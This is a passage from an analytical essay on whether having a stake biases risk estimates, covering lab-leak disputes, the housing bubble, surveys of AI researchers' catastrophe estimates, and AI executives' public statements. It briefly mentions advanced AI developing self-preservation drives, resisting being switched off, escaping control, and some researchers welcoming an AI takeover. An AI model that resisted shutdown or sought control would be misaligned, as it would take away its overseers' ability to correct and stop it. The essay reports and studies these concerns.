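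Most of the remaining gap depends on whether the safeguards can fail together. Suppose there are six, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all six fail together one time in a million. But if one accident in every 1,000 defeats all of them at once, because nobody realises that an exposure has happened, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, however good each safeguard is on its own. One such accident was disclosed in 2014, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said its staff had contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu with H5N1 and unknowingly sent it to another laboratory. Vaccines and isolation after an exposure depend on someone knowing which virus is in the sample.

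A tiny probability is also only as reliable as the argument for it. A reader might be 99.9% sure that Fouchier's calculation is right, and think that if it is wrong, the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby (0.0001) applies. Her estimate of the annual risk would then be at least 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million, which is about 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

Both sides had stakes. Fouchier needed permission and money to continue his research, and the American government had paused funding for such experiments in October 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly campaigned against the work and would have been embarrassed if it turned out to be harmless. Each side made assumptions that favoured the policy it wanted. But Fouchier also knew his own laboratory far better than they did, and a scientist who thought such work was likely to cause a pandemic would be unlikely to build a laboratory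 for it. Estimates can also differ widely without a motive, since dozens of research teams who received the same data on immigration reached conflicting answers.

Asking each side to apply its method to a case where it has nothing to gain could help reveal bias. Fouchier could estimate the risk from a rival's laboratory with the same equipment, and Lipsitch and Inglesby could estimate the risk from flu research that they support. If either side changed its assumptions with the project, that would be better evidence of bias than the size of the gap between their estimates. Disputes over p(doom) would be harder to test this way, because few people write down the probabilities they multiply.

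### Leaders who needed their policy to work

Political leaders also judge dangers that their own policies create. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined 26 international crises in his 1981 book *Between Peace and War*. Some began when a government challenged a rival's important commitment and expected the rival to back down. Lebow found that these governments often had little evidence that the rival would give way, but they usually had an urgent need for success because they were weak at home or expected their strategic position to get worse. He concluded that this need led them to believe the policy would work and to discount warnings that it wouldn't.

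One of his examples is the American advance into North Korea in 1950. In early October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. President Harry Truman's government had decided to unify Korea by force, and its opponents at home were accusing it of weakness towards communism. Most senior officials thought the warning was a bluff. American troops crossed the parallel, and China attacked within weeks.

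As with experts, it is hard to tell whether officials discounted a message because of what they wanted or because they distrusted its source. American officials thought the Indian ambassador sympathised with Beijing, so they would have given his message little weight even if they had wanted nothing from the war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that many apparent cases of wishful thinking by statesmen have other explanations, including their prior expectations.

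Hindsight makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. Suppose leaders ignore 100 warnings, of which 90 are bluffs. The other 10 lead to disasters, which historians write about. Someone who studied only those 10 would conclude that leaders are always wrong to dismiss warnings, although they were right nine times out of ten. Some of Lebow's crises ended without a war, which reduces this problem. But if leaders ignored a warning and nothing happened, it may never have become a crisis, so it wouldn't be in his sample.

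A historian who knows that a leader made a reckless decision can also nearly always name a pressure that explains it, because nearly every government has opponents at home and worries about its position abroad. A fair test would include leaders who heeded a warning under the same pressure and leaders who ignored one under little pressure.

Even when a leader's need is well documented, it may only have made him willing to accept more risk, without changing his estimate of that risk. Diplomatic records tend to describe an attack as "unlikely", which could mean 5% or 30%, so they seldom show whether his estimate also changed.

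Comparing officials within one government is more promising. If motive mattered, officials who read the same cables but weren't responsible for the policy should have taken the warnings more seriously. Some American diplomats did argue in 1950 against treating Zhou's message as a bluff. But officials who doubt a policy tend not to be in charge of it, so this comparison also has a selection effect.

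### What mortgage managers did with their own money

People usually lose little if they are wrong in a survey answer or a diplomatic cable. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines private decisions in which Wall Street managers had more to lose. After American house prices collapsed in 2007–2009, many people suspected that Wall Street had foreseen the crash and kept selling mortgage investments anyway. If so, the managers were lying when they sounded confident, and their private decisions should show that they expected a crash.

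The researchers took names from the attendance list of the American Securitization Forum's 2006 conference, the industry's largest. Securitisation means pooling mortgages and selling shares in the payments to investors. They selected mid-level managers who bought and sold these investments, and looked up their personal home transactions in public records. They did the same for two comparison groups: financial analysts who covered large companies but not housebuilders, and lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts also earned Wall Street bonuses, so spare income was less likely to explain any difference between their home transactions and the managers'.

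A home is a large part of most people's wealth, even at these salaries, and people don't buy one to please an employer. A manager who privately thought that a 30% fall in prices was as likely as a further 10% rise would expect to lose $100,000 on average by buying a second home for $1 million. She might keep the house her children lived in, because moving is expensive and crashes are hard to time, but she would have no reason to buy another. Cheng and his co-authors therefore focused on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes. They left out first homes, which people buy when they need somewhere to live.

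They found no sign that the managers knew a crash was coming. The managers didn't sell beforehand, and during the boom of 2004–2006 they increased their exposure to housing, mainly by buying second homes and trading up. They did this more than the comparison groups, and the difference was larger in Southern California than around New York. In Los Angeles, prices rose by more than 170% between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by over 40%. Overall, the managers' homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the analysts and lawyers, and managers whose firms did badly in the crisis did particularly badly.

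The managers' choices about their own homes are good evidence that most of them meant what they said about housing in general, but they don't show that the managers believed in every product they sold. In emails that came out in later lawsuits, people in the business called some of their mortgage investments garbage. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their own homes reveal little about what they thought of those loans. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see the rest of the managers' finances, and some managers may have protected themselves by betting against housing companies.

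Inside knowledge is a poor explanation for the managers' optimism. If they had been optimistic because they understood the market better, they should have done at least as well as lawyers who knew nothing about it, but they did worse. This was only one crash, and a well-informed person can be unlucky. Still, the managers had the best access to the evidence, and it did not make them cautious.

Selection remains a possible explanation, since someone who thinks that house prices always rise is more likely both to make a career in mortgages and to buy a second home. The researchers also allow that a person who processed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble, in which case the managers' main mistake was to bet so heavily on a guess. They mention Bénabou's theory of contagious denial as one way wishful thinking could have spread through the industry. The poor results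 of managers at the worst-hit firms fit that theory, but could also mean that those firms hired optimists.

Because home purchases are dated, researchers could compare the same managers' purchases before and after they moved into mortgages. If the managers had bought as cautiously as lawyers before the move and less cautiously afterwards, a lifelong faith in housing would not explain the change. The best test would be a bank that reassigned staff to its mortgage desk for reasons unrelated to their views, such as the closure of another department. Researchers could use colleagues who kept their old jobs to measure how much everyone's optimism had grown in the boom. Even then, the reassigned staff might have learned from unusually optimistic coworkers on the mortgage desk, without wanting to believe them.

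Of the existing studies, this one comes closest to proving that a mistaken belief was sincere. The toxicology surveys come closest to showing that people with a stake treat an unwelcome finding differently from a welcome one, because respondents judged the same method with and without the unwelcome finding. Neither this study nor the surveys observed people acquiring a stake. The experiments in which advisers learned of a commission early or late did, but the commission was only a few dollars.

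Private spending would be a weaker test of beliefs about AI catastrophe. A banker who foresaw the housing crash could profit by selling her second home, but nobody could profit from correctly predicting extinction. Spending also might not show which outcome someone expects. An AI researcher who expected extinction within ten years might stop saving for retirement, but so might one who expected AI to make everyone so rich that savings would be pointless.

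## Surveys and interviews on AI risk, by employer and by values

The toxicology surveys were informative because industry and university staff answered the same questions about the same hazards. Several teams have similarly asked people who build AI and people who study it how dangerous they think it is. If stakes lower estimates of danger, company staff should sound less worried than academics. So far the only clear difference in that direction is that company staff trust companies more, and they are more worried than academics about AI improving itself.

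### Industry staff, academics and safety researchers

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Seven concern how dangerous AI is or whether safety work is worthwhile. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

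| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
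| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Industry staff were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with an average rating 0.30 points above that of academics. Field gives the size of each group only as a share. The industry share, 16.3%, would be about 18 of the 111 people surveyed, but no whole numbers of people out of 111 produce the published shares. A total of 86 does, with 14 in industry, probably because some of the 111 dropped out before they reached the question about their work. The industry averages also fit a group of 14. One is 3.57, which is 50 divided by 14, and all the others in the table are also whole numbers divided by 14. The academics' averages fit 55 people and the safety researchers' fit 7.

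Ratings of the first statement had a standard deviation of 1.19. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one sample to the next, is then

1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55) ≈ 0.36.

The gap is about 0.84 standard errors. If the wider populations of industry staff and academics held identical views, samples of this size would still show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.30 points, a researcher would need about 250 people in each group.

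The other rows don't show a consistent pattern either. Industry staff leaned towards seeing less danger than academics on the first three statements and towards more concern on the next three, and no difference exceeds 1.3 standard errors. Industry staff also agreed less than any other group that safety work is a waste of time, although an engineer whose product launch has to wait for safety checks has a good reason to say it is.

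Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.70 points on the first statement, or about 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Motivated reasoning could raise safety researchers' estimates, but selection is the more obvious explanation, since hardly anyone would take a job preventing a catastrophe they didn't think was a real risk. Most of the seven safety researchers had also been through the same AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which funded Field's survey, so they may have learned the same arguments from the same people.

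Working in industry is also a poor measure of a person's stake in AI. Someone who builds fraud detectors for an insurer counts as an industry respondent but would lose little from a moratorium on advanced AI, while a professor who holds shares in an AI company counts as an academic. A survey designed to test the hypothesis would ask respondents whether they hold such shares and when they acquired them.

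### The largest surveys

The medians of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 come from much larger surveys of AI researchers, in a series that began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a post about its methods, includes one comparison by employer. In 2023, the median was at least 5% among respondents in industry and among those in academia.

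So company researchers, like academics, typically don't think the risk is negligible. But the comparison can't show whether the two groups agree. AI Impacts was checking whether people who recognised its name had inflated the results, so it only had to report that no group's median fell below 5%. Medians are also a poor way to compare groups when people answer in round numbers. If 52% of company staff and 48% of academics said 5%, and everyone else said 10%, the medians would be 5% and 10% although the groups hardly differed.

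The people with the most at stake are probably the least represented in this sample. For the December 2024 round, the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, according to Portfolio. The group thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. A company researcher who still publishes there may work on less secret projects and own fewer shares than a colleague who trains the largest models.

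### Trust in companies

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Pew Research Center report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies. Field's survey asked a different question and was too small to establish such a contrast. The 21-point gap in the Pew survey would be about three standard errors even if each group had only 100 people.

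The question measures trust in the sector that employs the company experts, not how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. An expert might trust companies and still fear what a terrorist or a hostile state could do with their models. Another might think companies are reckless with private data but see no real risk of extinction. "Responsibly" could mean avoiding misuse, privacy violations or extinction.

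The result resembles the toxicologists' distrust of a cancer test. Company and university experts had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, so company experts' extra confidence is in companies, not institutions in general. Loyalty or self-interest could explain it, but so could knowing the people who do the work. People who think companies are irresponsible may also prefer university jobs. University experts aren't neutral either, because companies hire away their colleagues and can afford far more computing power. Having a stake evidently doesn't stop everyone from expressing doubts, since nearly two in five company experts had little faith in their own sector.

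Pew also asked people whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, which is close to asking whether they have a stake in it. Of the experts, 76% expected to benefit, and 56% thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, the figures were 24% and 17%. The same pattern appears within the expert sample, where men were more likely than women both to expect to benefit (81% against 64%) and to think AI would be good for the country (63% against 36%).

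So groups that expect to gain are more hopeful, as motivated reasoning predicts. But people who honestly think AI will do a lot of good will usually expect to benefit from it themselves. These are also group averages, so they don't show whether the individuals who expected to gain were the optimistic ones. Experts as a whole trusted companies hardly more than the public did, with 55% of experts and 59% of American adults saying they had little or no confidence in them.

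### Researchers who take self-improvement seriously

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. The interviewees included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who expressed little concern were mostly academics, rather than the company researchers we would expect if stakes simply made people play down danger.

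Company researchers said their leaders raise AI risk and encourage staff to discuss it, while the academics described workplaces that discourage such discussion. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that raising such risks could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, but that is an outsider's impression of universities. The professor and the student, speaking about their own workplaces, described a professional stake in sounding sceptical.

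Participants generally said that their colleagues shared their views. A newcomer looks naive for laughing at self-improving AI in a company where everyone discusses it, or for taking it seriously in a sceptical university department. Identity-protective cognition is therefore as likely among academics as among company staff.

Inside knowledge is a strong rival explanation here. A former company researcher said that staff remember what the systems could do two years earlier and the mistaken arguments that progress would stop. Participants at the companies also mentioned selection, saying that academics who are "deep believers" tend to leave for the companies. More sceptical participants suspected that the companies exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors. The interviews were anonymous, so participants had little to gain by speaking to please investors, but people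 can also sincerely overestimate the power of what they build.

These results suggest that a stake may affect two separate judgments. The probability of a catastrophe from powerful AI is

P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(catastrophe, if it does).

A company researcher has a reason to want a high estimate of the chance that powerful AI is built, because that would make her work important and her shares valuable, and a low estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. An academic who has built a career on the limits of current methods has a reason to want a low estimate of the first chance. Suppose the company researcher's estimates are 80% and 10%, and the academic's are 20% and 40%. Both then have a p(doom) of 8%, and a survey that recorded only that figure would miss their disagreement.

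There are hints of this pattern elsewhere. Portfolio notes that the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which makes regular forecasts, expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In Field's 2025 survey, industry staff were slightly less likely than academics to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, and slightly more likely to say that AIs will be tools without goals. The survey had 14 industry respondents, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

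Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They found seven others by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", so the academics they interviewed had probably thought about the subject more than most.

Opinion may also have moved since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. The poll is small and doesn't separate company staff from academics, but it suggests the idea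 has become more respectable than the PhD student found it a year earlier.

### Who replies, and to what question

About 15% of those invited responded to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and 10% responded to the next one. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried researchers are. For example, if those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, their true share in the December 2024 round would be about 34%, not the 51% found among respondents.

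AI Impacts argues that the bias is much smaller than that. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", it paid participants, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows why the vague invitation matters. Its respondents had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and their estimates were high.

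Even if the overall response bias is modest, a comparison between employers is reliable only if the bias is the same in each group. Suppose a third of academics and a third of company staff privately put the risk at 10% or more. Suppose also that worried academics are twice as likely to reply as other academics, but worried company staff are no more likely to reply than their colleagues because they fear their answers might leak. The survey would then find that 50% of academics and 33% of company staff are worried, and a reader might mistake the 17-point gap for evidence of motivated reasoning.

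Selection can work in the other direction when an organisation seeks out worried insiders. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and published 12 of them. One participant put the chance of human extinction at about half. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some people keep a high estimate while working for a company that builds AI, but not how many do.

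Wording also changes the answers, sometimes by more than any employer gap measured so far. In the December 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The survey team can't fully explain the 56-year difference. Two groups of experts may therefore give different answers only because their questions were worded differently.

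The forecasting panel had a similar problem. One question asked members to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The average prediction was 23%, and the organisers at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. They corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who thinks her colleagues are slow to notice change could answer 23% and still believe that rapid progress is much more likely.

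### Familiarity with the arguments

Field prefers an explanation for scepticism that is unrelated to stakes, namely that many AI researchers haven't encountered the arguments for danger. One central idea in those arguments is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. In the 2025 survey, 63% of respondents had never heard the term or had only heard of it. The survey also asked about scalable oversight, the study of how humans can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

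Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Familiarity is more likely to explain why safety researchers differ from everyone else than why industry and universities might differ, because few company staff or academics had heard the specialist terms.

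Worry may also lead to familiarity. Someone who fears that AI will escape control has more reason to read about scalable oversight than someone who finds the idea silly. People with a stake in AI could also stay unfamiliar with the field if they avoid reading what they would rather not believe. To test whether reading changes minds, Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had no more effect than the magazine article. However, reading for less than five minutes is a weak substitute for knowing a field, and only a couple of dozen people read each text.

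AI Impacts found evidence against a strong effect in a much larger sample. In 2023 it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. If researchers were sceptical mainly because they hadn't considered the question, this group should have given a lower figure. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because a person can think about a subject for years without learning its technical vocabulary.

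### Values and political identity

Cultural cognition could also affect people's views of AI, regardless of their employer. The most direct test so far is a 2023 study by Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who surveyed more than 3,000 American adults and about 400 technology workers studying for a computer science degree. They found that individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology helped to explain people's attitudes to AI. The technology workers were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but not more supportive of regulating it.

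Those attitudes to particular uses of AI and to rules about them are mostly value judgments, and a person's values ought to influence how much regulation she wants. The cultural cognition hypothesis also claims that values change what she believes will happen. To test that, researchers would have to ask individualists and egalitarians to estimate the probability of an outcome, preferably after giving both groups the same evidence, as Kahan did with nanotechnology.

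Democrats and Republicans differ little on regulating AI. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. That nine-point gap is small by American standards, and much smaller than the 50-point gap over the fictional climate scientist. In August 2024, a view on AI was not yet a reliable sign of party loyalty, so identity-protective cognition should have had little effect on most of the public. It could already have been strong among the "doomers" and "accelerationists" who argue about AI online.

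The values of the people who run surveys may also matter, because they choose the questions. *Visions, values, voices*, by a University College London team that studies science and society, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in summer 2024 to learn about their values and hopes. Asked to name their main concern about AI in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. A few months later, AI Impacts, which has ties to the AI safety community, asked for a probability and got a median of 10%, so sceptics and campaigners can each cite a survey that supports their view.

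The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still think more often about fake videos. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, and 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. AI Impacts also estimates the London survey's response rate at only 4%.

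AI Impacts' latest survey also shows that people can agree on the level of risk without agreeing on policy. When respondents chose the global pace of development over the next five years that would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Since 51% put the risk at 10% or more and only 34% chose a slower pace, at least 17% of respondents must have given such an estimate without wanting AI to slow down. Some of them may think the benefits are worth a 10% risk. Others may doubt that slowing down would reduce it, which is a separate factual question. Asking only for p(doom) would not distinguish either group from campaigners who want development to stop.

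## Statements and conduct of people with stakes in AI

The surveys of AI researchers probably miss many of the people with the most to gain. But there is other evidence about executives and senior researchers at the leading companies, who give interviews, sign open letters, own shares and sometimes resign. Some of their public statements fit poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the people with the largest holdings are the least worried.

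### Owners who state high risks

Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which could be worth $2 trillion after it goes public. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, has put the risk as high as 20%. "Badly" is vaguer than extinction, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but both are well above the 10% median in the latest large survey of AI researchers.

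A defender of the hypothesis could reply that Amodei would have said 40% if he owned nothing. That may be true, but nobody can show it, and someone who gives this answer in every case is no longer predicting anything. The order of events is easier to examine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he entered the field in 2014 and was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so his worry came before his stake. It hasn't visibly faded since. In September 2026, with the flotation approaching, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the last few months had convinced him that companies must slow down, so if his shares were making him less worried, something else was outweighing their effect.

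In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it.

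The letter is weak evidence about anyone's p(doom). The signatories gave no probabilities, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Some signatories even doubted the request itself. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Signatories also had fairly little to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and a slowdown that applied to everyone wouldn't put any signatory's employer at a disadvantage. No one knows how many employees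 read the letter and declined to sign.

Everyone who signed endorsed the claim that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. More than a thousand people with stakes in AI have therefore said publicly that their employers can't easily stop alone.

### Huang and Zuckerberg

Other people with large stakes play down the danger. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* values the company at $5.3 trillion and Huang's own fortune at $182 billion. A slowdown in AI development would probably reduce Nvidia's sales. In September 2026 Huang said that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and that the warnings had no basis in science. When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him,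 he answered that the company's success depends on the safe deployment of AI.

Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a probability of 0%. Huang probably meant 0% as emphasis, since he also called concerns about AI safety legitimate. His estimate runs only to the end of 2030, which makes him sound further from people worried about AI risk than he may be. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, would give it only about 4% by then, and less if the danger grows as the systems improve.

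Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown in the same month without giving a probability. He wrote that each lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and mentioned the threat of legal liability (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), a fuller account, reports that he also said customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same.

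His argument is stronger for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. Its expected liability is $1 billion, the full expected damage, so it has a good reason to be careful. Now suppose the damage would be $100 trillion. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. If the release would earn $20 billion, the company gains by going ahead, although the expected damage is 50 times that amount.

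Zuckerberg might have missed this because he would like incentives to be enough, or he might think that catastrophes on that scale are too improbable to matter. His post doesn't show which. Zhao, his chief AI scientist, signed the July letter and warned in a comment of "unprecedented social and safety risks", so working for Meta doesn't determine what a person thinks. A stake can also affect beliefs other than p(doom), such as whether incentives are enough.

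### Beliefs that let a worried person keep building

An official who has staked her career on a national AI programme could justify continuing it by lowering her estimate of the risk. A company leader has other ways to justify continuing, because her decision also depends on what would happen if she stopped.

Suppose an executive with shares in an AI company puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% if the company keeps building, and at 30% if it withdraws and leaves the field to less careful rivals. By her figures, building lowers the risk by 5 points. A critic agrees about the 25% but thinks withdrawing would lower the risk to 20%, because the company's releases push its rivals to move faster. Both would give a p(doom) of 25%. If her shares are the reason she says 30% and not 20%, a survey of p(doom) would not detect their influence, even though her estimate of the risk from withdrawing decides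 whether she should keep building.

In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon wrote that staff at Anthropic think nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. He thinks betting on this should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. Amodei has made a version of the argument, writing that not building AI either denies people its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an earlier essay by Amodei, criticises him for committing himself to the race on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

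The belief may well be correct, since several companies and at least two countries are building advanced AI. But Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pushing ahead. This is one person's impression after four months at the company. It is also what we would expect if motivated reasoning affected beliefs about rivals but not beliefs about AI itself.

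Leaders may also believe that their own company makes the whole industry safer. Amodei says Anthropic set out to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". In his November 2026 essay, he rejects the comparison of building AI to a dice throw with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build it. That is clearly true to some extent, and a good reason not to treat p(doom) as a constant. It also means that even the person most alarmed by the danger can see his own company as part of the remedy.

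Another belief is that researchers will solve the problem in time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes "deeply in our ability to prevail" and calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Amodei's employee Hubinger, who leads the work on the problem, as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger added that they aren't clearly on track to have one. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger also thinks Anthropic is doing its best, so he seems to have kept his faith in the company without being assured that it will succeed.

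Some people can continue without any of these beliefs. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading labs off the record, and described their motives to the podcast host Qureshi. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, some think the technology is coming whatever anyone does, and some want to secure their own future before automation creates a "permanent underclass". A few don't care whether humans stay in charge, or would prefer that AIs took over. Because their values differ from most people's, they assign a small loss L to humans losing control, so they can state a high probability of that outcome and keep building without deceiving themselves.

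Beliefs about rivals and about one's own influence are even harder to check than p(doom). Extinction by a given date either happens or does not, but nobody will observe what would have happened if Anthropic had closed in 2026. If there is no catastrophe, its leaders can say that their caution prevented one, and if there is, they can say that a rival would have caused it anyway. The company's actions also partly determine what its rivals do. A leader who says that competitors will never agree to slow down may make them less willing to try, and then treat their reluctance as confirmation.

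Some indirect checks are possible. If Anthropic causes others to compete on safety, they should copy its measures, and OpenAI's promise to match its commitment on outside evaluators is slight evidence of this. If Anthropic mainly speeds up the race, competitors should bring forward their releases whenever it launches a stronger model. Researchers could also ask staff at every company whether the world would be in more danger if their employer closed. If staff at five companies all think their own is more careful than the average of the other four, at least one group must be wrong, because the least careful company can't be above that average. If all five groups think theirs is the most careful, at least four are wrong. This wouldn't identify the honest group, but it would show that staff believe in their own employer more often than the facts justify.

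### Talk of danger as promotion

All of this assumes that executives mean what they say about the danger, which many people doubt. Sun told Qureshi that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. If the warnings are marketing too, the speaker's real estimate of the risk may be close to zero. The timing of some warnings gives this suspicion some support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had submitted draft papers for a flotation, and xAI had raised $20 billion, when their leaders spoke in favour of a slower pace.

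Huang said that the people predicting doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" and want relief from existing laws, Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, likewise urged the public to be deeply suspicious of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while calling for new rules. Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI* adds that Ferguson didn't name Anthropic, but that the company had asked for permission to work with rivals on slowing some kinds of development. The request is weak evidence of motive. Competition law can stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would need the same exemption as one that wanted a cartel.

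Acts that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity, at least where sincere and insincere people would act differently. We would expect someone who warns of danger as advertising to be calmer in private than in public, keep her shares, and stop warning once it hurt sales, whereas a sincere person would be at least as frightened in private and might give up money. Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private counts against the view that the warnings are promotion, though it rests on his word. Hubinger's post also counts against it, because a marketing department would be unlikely to announce, weeks before a flotation, that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. Axios reports that people outside the labs hear such statements as a safety alarm, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

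Critics most often demand that worried AI companies stop building, but a company that sincerely believes its rivals are less careful would also keep building. Giving away shares is a better test of motives because it doesn't weaken the company against its rivals, so a belief about those rivals is no reason to keep the shares.

### Giving up shares, or keeping them

Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic after four months. He told Mills that staff must stay for six months before any shares become theirs. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says that the company's reputation for safety had helped attract him.

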